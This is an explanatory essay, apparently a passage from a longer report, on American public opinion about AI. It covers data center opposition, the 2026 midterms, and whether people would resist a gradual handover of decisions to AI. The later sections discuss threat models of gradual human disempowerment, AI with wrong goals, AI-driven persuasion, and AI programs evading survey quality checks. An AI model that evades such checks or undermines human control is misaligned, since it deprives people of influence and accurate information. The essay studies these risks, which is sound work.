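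Partisanship cannot explain most of the public's unease about AI. Concern jumped in 2023, while Joe Biden was president, and in 2026, despite Trump's position, about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Neither party has convinced the public that it would handle AI well. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's record on AI, but about four in ten trusted neither party on the issue, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped to handle it.

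The Annenberg survey also asked whether Kamala Harris, who lost to Trump in 2024, would have done a better or worse job than he had in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 24% answered "about the same", more than on any other issue. Still, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought she would have done better. That 65-point gap is narrower than the gaps of 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy, but it is too wide to suggest that people judge AI policy without regard to party.

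### Opposition to data centers

Data centers, the large buildings full of servers that run AI and other computing services, make AI easier to see. Some use as much electricity as a city. When pollsters ask whether people would oppose a new one in their area, they are measuring relative preference, because the question is about adding to the data centers that already exist.

Construction and opposition have both grown. The capacity of American data centers under construction rose by 48% between December 2025 and June 2026, according to The National's *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026). In September 2025, 44% of Americans would have welcomed a data center nearby, according to Fortune (2025). By early 2026, the Annenberg survey found 21% in favor and 49% opposed. Around seven in ten were opposed in a Gallup poll that May. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely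 reject data centers* reports that 76% of voters were opposed in NBC's November exit poll.

This looks like a thermostatic response, but opposition may have risen less during 2026 than it appears. In the February Annenberg survey, 30% of people were neutral. Among those with an opinion, 70% were opposed (49 of every 70), the same as Gallup's figure two months later, so a poll that pushed people to choose a side might have found 70% opposition in February. The fall in support since September 2025 is harder to dismiss, because Annenberg's figure for support is only 30% even without the neutral answers, though this also compares answers to different questions.

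Opposition rose along with construction, but electricity prices and campaign advertising rose at the same time. There are too few surveys to separate the effect of construction from the effect of politicians encouraging anger about it.

### What voters decided in November 2026

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided dozens of local measures on data centers. In *Voters favored limiting data center development*, written for the election tracker Ballotpedia, Bonatesta (2026) counted 41 measures, and the side that wanted limits won 40. In *Data Center Doldrums*, Lundry (2026) counted 47, of which that side won 46. Part of the difference is that Lundry included seven local pauses on construction in Maine, while Bonatesta included three. Both used unofficial results. Ohio's election boards had until November 24 to certify theirs, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on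 the Ballot* (2026), but most margins were far too wide for late ballots to change the result.

No state voted on a statewide data center ban, so the headline of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) is misleading. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) reports that supporters of a statewide ban in Ohio on data centers above 25 megawatts did not collect the required 413,487 signatures in time. Ohio instead had 21 local measures. Three places banned data centers completely, and eight adopted partial bans, many of which cover only the largest sites. Voters in Wilmington rejected four rezonings that would have let a developer build there. The other six measures included a requirement in Grove City that voters approve large developments and one in Perry that developers seeking certain tax breaks provide financial guarantees.

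By September, residents had put 31 of 38 data center measures on the ballot by petition, according to Montminy, so most of the votes took place where opponents had already organized. Opponents could therefore have won repeatedly even if the country were evenly divided, but the results probably didn't exaggerate opposition much. The side favoring limits took 73% of about 260,000 votes in Lundry's count, slightly less than the 76% of voters nationally who told NBC they would oppose a data center in their community.

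Support for restrictions seems to have depended partly on how a measure described the choice. The restricting side averaged 81% in advisory votes on whether residents wanted data centers at all, 71% on bans above a certain size, and 51% on procedural rules that never mentioned data centers. It lost only once, in Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75% of 430 voters rejected a procedural rule requiring an independent review and public hearing for large industrial projects. If residents had mainly wanted more control over local development, the procedural rules should have done about as well as the bans.

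### AI, electricity bills or the building next door

Voters could oppose a data center without opposing AI. In a survey that OpenAI paid for, the polling firm TrueDot found that higher electricity bills were the leading worry (23%), followed by harm from AI (15%), strain on the power grid (15%) and water use (13%). The researchers behind an August survey of 1,000 adults write in Talking Points Memo (2026) that when people explained their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, 13% distrust of AI and its industry, and 10% utility costs.

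The surveys' results differ on bills, perhaps because complaints about power and water in people's own words could fit more than one category. The results for AI are fairly close, with roughly one person in seven naming it as their main concern.

Distance matters much more. In a Stockton University poll of people in New Jersey, 40% supported and 40% opposed data centers in the country as a whole, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. The same people answered all three questions, so the 25-point difference between national and local opposition comes from where the data centers would go, not from views of AI.

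Views of AI still have some influence on attitudes toward data centers. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed data centers in their communities, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them. People who dislike AI have one more reason to object to a data center, and people who already object to its noise may be more ready to believe the worst about AI.

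Electricity bills were a political issue before most towns voted on data centers. Democrats unseated two Republicans on Georgia's utility commission in November 2025 after a campaign about rate increases, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025). Data centers were one cause of rising bills, along with grid repairs and protection against extreme weather. A voter who blames data centers for the whole increase is reacting to AI's growth, but more strongly than the facts justify. Lundry's explanation is that people can vote against a data center but not against the price of groceries.

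The local votes are good evidence of a reaction against building data centers, but only indirect evidence of a reaction against AI. Residents of a town that bans data centers can use chatbots as much as before, because the servers can be in another state.

### Did data centers decide the midterms?

The Democrats' victory in Congress on the same day is even harder to interpret. Governing parties usually lose votes anyway, and CBS News (2026) described the election as a referendum on Trump in which most voters disapproved of his tariffs, his immigration enforcement and the war with Iran.

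In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centers crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor. Far more voters, around 90%, gave one of those two answers about government corruption and the cost of living. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) acknowledges that only 3% named data centers as the country's most important issue in a pre-election NBC poll.

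An experiment by TrueDot shows why such figures differ so much. It asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half first whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33% reported an influence. OpenAI had an interest in the lower number, but because respondents were assigned at random, the wording is the likely cause of the 24-point difference.

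Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) tried to measure the effect by looking at which candidates lost. Newsweek had rated members of Congress from AI skeptic to AI booster, and in an early tally 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were boosters. Two of the five Republican senators who lost were also boosters, which is 40%, though Newsweek printed 60%. The article doesn't give the number of winning Republicans who were boosters. If 170 of 200 Republican members were boosters, 15 random defeats would include about 13 of them, and the tally would be no evidence that AI affected the results.

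However, Democrats who featured data centers in their advertisements tended to do worse than Democrats who did not, according to Reason. This may be because Republicans had also turned against data centers, so the issue did not set Democrats apart. Democrats in difficult districts may also have been more likely to use the issue. In the August survey, opponents of data centers were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. But anger about prices could have moved people both toward the Democrats and against data centers.

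### How politicians responded

Politicians began changing their positions well before the election. Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had called his state the "epicenter of AI development" and appeared with Google executives to announce a $40 billion investment. In the summer of 2026 he told regulators to hold up data center projects until they had made sure the projects were not raising Texans' electricity bills, according to WXPR's *Governors' races including Wisconsin are being increasingly buffeted by the toxic politics* (2026). The advocacy group Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some permits, and Texas shut down the automatic system issuing them. Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who called his pause one "in name only" and promised a moratorium.

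Democrats changed course too. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania had recruited data centers, but in August he stopped giving them priority for permits and set conditions for a tax exemption. In Wisconsin, David Crowley opposed a moratorium on data centers until his Republican opponent attacked him on the issue. He then supported a moratorium and went on to win.

These reversals are examples of policy representation, and they suggest that politicians respond when they expect voters to punish them, whether or not the issue would have lost them the election. KSL's *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* reports that of 34 winning candidates for governor, 32 supported stronger regulation or restrictions and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. The five states where Democrats took the governorship from Republicans have 37% of the country's planned data center capacity.

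So far the effect on construction has been small. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports more than 300 local bans but only three delayed developments, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts. That is about 6% of the 38 gigawatts that companies expect to bring into operation by 2027. Local bans may also move construction more than they reduce it. The investment bank Morgan Stanley expects new state rules to divide the country into areas that are open to data centers and areas that are not.

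The new governors' promises could provide a better test of the public's reaction than any poll so far. If some states halt construction and others don't, pollsters can ask residents of both the same question before and after the halt. The thermostatic model predicts that opposition will ease where construction stops, because residents will have got what they asked for. If opposition stays just as high there, people probably either want less construction than they used to or were never objecting mainly to its pace.

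## Would the public resist a gradual handover of decisions to AI?

Neighbors can see a data center and vote against it, but it is much harder to notice when an insurance reviewer starts approving whatever an AI system recommends, or when a legislator's staff let one draft a bill. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that many such changes, each sensible to the people who make it, could leave humans with little influence over their economies, cultures and governments. This could happen without any AI system seizing power. Firms and governments would hand over decisions because AI made them faster or more cheaply, and those that refused would lose out to competitors that didn't.

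According to Kulveit and colleagues, people influence institutions in two ways. They act deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people's work, which gives even a dictator a reason to keep the police and the workforce reasonably content. The researchers think this dependence may protect people more than voting does, and that it is easy to overlook because no state has ever existed without it.

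### What a vote would be worth

Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that runs on AI with one funded by oil revenue, which can neglect its citizens because it doesn't need their taxes. Soldiers and police officers sometimes refuse orders, but automated forces might not, and better surveillance could stop protests before they began. Elections would still take place, but they would have less effect on what the state did, because politicians would rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass and what existing laws meant.

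This is largely a prediction about $g$, the share of the gap between policy and public preference that policymakers close each year. In the earlier example, where policy was pushed steadily by 2 points a year and the public never adapted, the gap settled at 8 points with $g$ at 0.25. If $g$ fell to 0.05, the gap would reach 40 points. Polls would record the growing discontent accurately, but it would take far more discontent to stop the gap from widening.

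Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that people would see the problem in time. The economy could grow and public services could improve while people made a smaller share of the decisions. Remedies could also backfire. If the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people could still buy things, but they would rely on the state for money even though it no longer needed them.

All of this is an argument from incentives and historical parallels. The paper gives no estimate of how fast human influence would decline.

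### Who would lose power, and who would fight back

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic's rough notes on the paper, objects that if AI did all the work, the income would go to the owners of capital, who are people. The leaders of the United States, China and a few AI companies would also have strong reasons to keep control, and they are few enough to coordinate. The critic guesses that, if developers can make AI do what people intend, all humans losing power is ten times less likely than either a small group taking most of the power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

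Both sides accept that states would have less reason to serve citizens whose work they no longer needed. They disagree about whether presidents and company heads would lose control as well, but the public's influence shrinks in either case.

The critic also argues that a slow problem leaves time to respond, and that handing decisions to well-behaved AI might be good for people, who are often selfish or incompetent. If delegation would be good for people, the public could reasonably prefer a high level of it, and accepting more would not be a failure to resist. The argument about time assumes that people notice the problem and that politicians still answer to them. In *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit complains that critics keep moving the burden of protecting human influence from one institution to another. For instance, when told that people may lose economic power,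 they reply that the state will redistribute income.

A sociological objection is closer to the thermostatic model. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios contain only positive feedback, in which each loss of influence leads to the next, and leave out the people who would organize against these losses. He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. He adds that many of the workers AI threatens today are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize.

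But the thermostatic loop also requires policy to respond to public resistance. Jedlička himself says the machine breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. He also expects AI companies, their employees and the firms that rely on them to form a bloc to defend AI, much as pensioners defend pensions.

### When governments automated a decision

Two older cases, which involved fairly simple formulas rather than AI in today's sense, show how differently the public can react. In August 2020, after England's government had canceled school exams because of the pandemic, the exam regulator used a formula to set final grades. The formula lowered almost 40% of the grades teachers had proposed. Students protested, and the government dropped it four days after the results came out.

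Australia's government took years to stop relying on an automated calculation that it used from 2016 to claim back welfare payments. The calculation spread a person's annual income evenly across the year, so it often produced false debts for people with irregular work. The government stopped relying on it in late 2019, during a court challenge, and later refunded hundreds of thousands of debts.

The English students got their grades on the same morning and could compare them. The Australians received letters one at a time, and each could easily assume the mistake was their own. The students' families probably also had more political influence than people on welfare.

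The third case does involve AI. In January 2026 Medicare began a six-year trial called WISeR in six states. It requires doctors to get approval before providing certain treatments, such as knee surgery for arthritis and injections for back pain. Six private companies review the requests with the help of AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) calls the trial one of the largest expansions of advance approval in the history of traditional Medicare.

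Rising prices gave the government a reason to act. According to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*, the average price of one covered service, skin substitutes for treating wounds, rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. But Hanson (2026) explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the companies' pay depends on requests that do not end in a paid claim. A clinician must review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal.

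CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026) reported that complaints about errors and delays soon followed. By March, officials had written to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of denials. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reported that in the first six months, use of the back injections fell by 15.0% in the trial states compared with the rest of the country, and use of the other covered services fell by 19.5%. The researchers could not tell whether patients had gone without wasteful care or care they needed. The comparison also can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of having to ask permission at all.

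Politicians objected before the trial started. The House Appropriations Committee unanimously adopted a ban on it in September 2025, according to a letter from three Democratic members of Congress urging colleagues to keep the ban in the final budget (Frankel, DelBene and Pocan, 2026). The trial went ahead anyway. In 2026 Lois Frankel worked with a Republican, Andy Harris, on another amendment to block it, according to Healthcare Dive. Democrats then tried to repeal the trial through a procedure for overturning agency rules, but the Senate voted 50 to 46 along party lines in July against taking up the measure, according to Becker's *Senate Republicans block effort to repeal Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*.

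WISeR therefore shows that a government's use of AI can provoke quick opposition in both parties and still continue. It is weaker evidence about the wider public, because only about 1.1 million people in traditional Medicare nationwide received one of the covered services in 2024, and many critics dislike advance approval whether a person or a computer handles it.

### What people refuse and what they use

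In surveys, most Americans reject AI as a decision-maker. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that, in a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults, fewer than one in ten would let AI decide on its own who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier medical procedure. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% would not allow AI any role. In a YouGov (2026) poll, 23% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, and 64% trusted it not much or not at all.

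In a Johns Hopkins University survey of 2,122 adults, more than 73% wanted a legal right to deal with a human in medicine, courts, schools and benefits offices, according to The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026). That support is strong, but someone can want the option of seeing a human official and still be happy to let a computer renew her benefits. A single survey also can't show whether demand for the right rises as governments automate more.

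Meanwhile, the share of adults in the Rutgers surveys who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72%, and 27% now use AI every day. Rising use is consistent with the refusals, because asking a chatbot for a recipe is very different from letting one decide on parole. Even among daily users, 48% say they are worried about AI, and 31% of employed adults say their job requires them to use it.

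People accept AI assistance much more readily than replacement by AI, but assistance can turn into replacement without any formal change. In the Rutgers survey, 34% would let AI help with hiring as long as it did not make the final call. WISeR formally meets that condition because a clinician makes every denial. Critics in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* warn of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a computer's recommendation, especially when work piles up. Suppose a reviewer overrules the system in 20 of every 100 cases in the first year and in 1 of 100 in the fifth. The system may have improved, or the reviewer may have stopped checking. A human made the final call in both years, so people who asked only for that have no obvious reason to complain.

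### Would people notice?

The public reacted to the defense budget partly because journalists report its size. There is no such figure for delegation to AI. American agencies publish lists of their uses of AI, but the lists do not show how many decisions each use affects or how often officials follow the AI's advice. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures that would help, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI and its role in courts and policymaking. Disclosure rules would also help, and about three quarters of people in the Rutgers survey want employers, companies and schools to say when AI evaluates someone.

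Personal experience of AI is a poor substitute for these figures. In the same survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of AI. When asked whether each of 12 statements about AI was accurate, they got 49% right, about the same as guessing.

News coverage has been good on WISeR, which has a name, a start date and patients willing to talk to reporters. But it took a lawsuit by a digital rights group to make officials' warnings to the companies public in late October, at least seven months after they were written. Journalists have much less to report on when an official quietly starts asking a chatbot for advice.

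It can also be unclear whom to blame. A Medicare patient who can't get an injection might blame her doctor, the reviewing clinician, the company, the software, the agency that hired the company or the president. Canadians had trouble telling two levels of government apart, and this case involves more parties.

Voters now have a party cue on AI, which they lacked two years ago. In the Rutgers surveys, the share of Democrats who were confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% between late 2024 and August 2026, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. The Washington Times (2026) reports a similar split over AI companies in another poll. The cue may encourage Democrats to resist handing decisions to AI while Donald Trump is president. If a Democratic successor delegated just as much, many of them might object less if they judge policy by the party in power.

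The public's reference point may already be moving. Support for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons fell from 81% in 2024 to 74% in 2025, according to the University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). People may be getting used to such weapons, or they may think their country needs them against rivals, but two surveys are too few to tell.

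Demand for rules has held up better. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked the same question about AI regulation twice in one year, and net support for more regulation was +57 in February and March and +60 in June and July. The difference could be sampling error, but there is no sign that people are losing interest.

### Decisions that no government makes

Firms and individuals do most of the delegating to AI. The thermostatic model describes what people want from government, so it barely applies to these decisions. Someone who dislikes how her bank uses AI can't express that by saying the government spends too much or too little.

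A borrower who wants a human loan officer can change banks, but this may not help. Suppose most borrowers prefer a human, but a bank using AI charges $100 less for a loan. Each borrower may decide they would rather save the $100. If enough do, banks will stop employing loan officers, partly because of the choices of people who would have voted to keep them but were never asked.

The handover becomes a political issue only when people ask for a rule, such as a right to human review of a refused loan. The public can then react to the rule as it does to other policies. Kulveit and colleagues expect such rules to serve mostly as stopgaps, because firms will try harder to get around a rule the more money it costs them. Countries that limit AI may also fall behind those that don't.

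### When AI influences opinion and polls

AI could also distort what people know, what they want and what pollsters record. So far, few people treat it as an authority on facts. In AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026), 9% of adults said they would be extremely or very likely to believe information because an AI bot had verified it, the lowest share for any of 12 reasons. People may still believe a chatbot's answer without thinking of it as verification.

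Chatbots could make the public better informed, for instance by explaining that a budget shrank after adjusting for inflation. But a chatbot's mistakes are a bigger problem than an individual voter's, because millions of people may get the same wrong answer from it, and those errors don't cancel out.

There is also good evidence that AI can change minds. In a 2025 experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, people debated either another person or the AI model GPT-4 online. When GPT-4 was given basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, the odds that the opponent moved toward its position were about 80% higher than when people debated another person. The researchers measured opinions right after the debate, so the effect may not last.

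*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models what leaders would do if persuasion became cheap. A leader in the model needs half of the public to support a policy and can pay to change opinion. Because the leader may want a different policy next year, a united public is a disadvantage.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A leader gains 4 units each year that their preferred policy is in place. Next year, the leader is equally likely to prefer either of two policies, and 80% of the public supports the one the leader wants now. The leader loses $x^2/100$ units by moving opinion $x$ points at first, and $x^2/200$ once persuasion becomes easier.

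| | Expected gain if support stays at 80% | Expected gain if the leader first lowers it to 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion costs $x^2/100$ | 6 | 5 |
| Persuasion costs $x^2/200$ | 6 | 6.5 |

When persuasion is expensive, a leader leaves public opinion alone. If the cost halves, the leader benefits from weakening support even for a policy they currently favor, because 70% support is easier to reverse next year than stronger support. Kunievsky finds that a single ruling group tends to push opinion toward an even split. If two opposed groups take turns in power, each also has a reason to build majorities that the other can't easily overturn, so the public may become more united or more divided.

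The thermostatic model treats the public's preferred level of policy as the goal that policy should follow. In Kunievsky's model, leaders choose that level by persuading the public, so close agreement between policy and opinion would no longer show that the public was in control. Kunievsky's model is theoretical, and it assumes that persuasion works and that nobody outside the ruling groups pushes back.

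Polls face a more immediate threat from AI programs that fill in online surveys. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood reported that one he had built passed 99.8% of the standard checks for inattentive or automated answers. If 450 people in a poll of 1,000 say "too little" and 200 say "too much", net support is +25. Adding 50 fake answers of "too much" lowers it to +19, a drop more than three times the size of the one Wlezien found after a 10% rise in total social spending. Even programs with no political aim would make polls understate real changes in opinion. If a fifth of the answers come from programs that never react to policy, a real drop of 10 points shows up as 8. Surveys that recruit volunteers online, as Rutgers did, are more exposed than those that select people at random.

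### Resistance or acceptance

People already want limits on AI, which is the best reason to expect resistance. Majorities in both parties think the government regulates AI too little, and the share of Americans who say AI makes them angry rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Automated decisions also harm identifiable people who can show the letter refusing them. When students in England protested against exam grades set by an algorithm, the government withdrew the grades within four days. Politicians changed their positions on data centers within months once they feared losing votes. As AI spreads into medicine, hiring and schools, more people will know someone it has harmed.

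The best reason to doubt that the public would resist is that most delegation, unlike the grading of England's exams, will consist of officials and employees accepting more and more of a system's suggestions while a human still signs the form. Many people will gain from faster service and cheaper products, and some will depend on AI for their living. Even WISeR, which is unusually easy to see and attack, has survived a year of opposition.

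The public could resist handing some decisions to AI and accept handing over others. Resistance seems most likely when a named government program denies people something they need, and least likely when a person formally stays in charge.

| What to track | Sign of resistance | Sign that resistance is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Net support for more AI regulation, with the same question every year | Rises as delegation grows, then eases after new rules | Falls although delegation grows and rules stay the same |
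| Opposition to AI deciding a few fixed cases alone, such as a parole request | Stays high | Falls, but returns when people learn how much has changed |
| How often human reviewers overrule AI, with independent checks of its errors | Reviewers catch most of the errors | Reviewers approve nearly everything, errors included |
| Unpopular government uses of AI | Governments change or end them | They continue through several elections |

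The last of these will soon be tested. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027 and could attach a ban on WISeR to a budget bill that Trump would find hard to veto.
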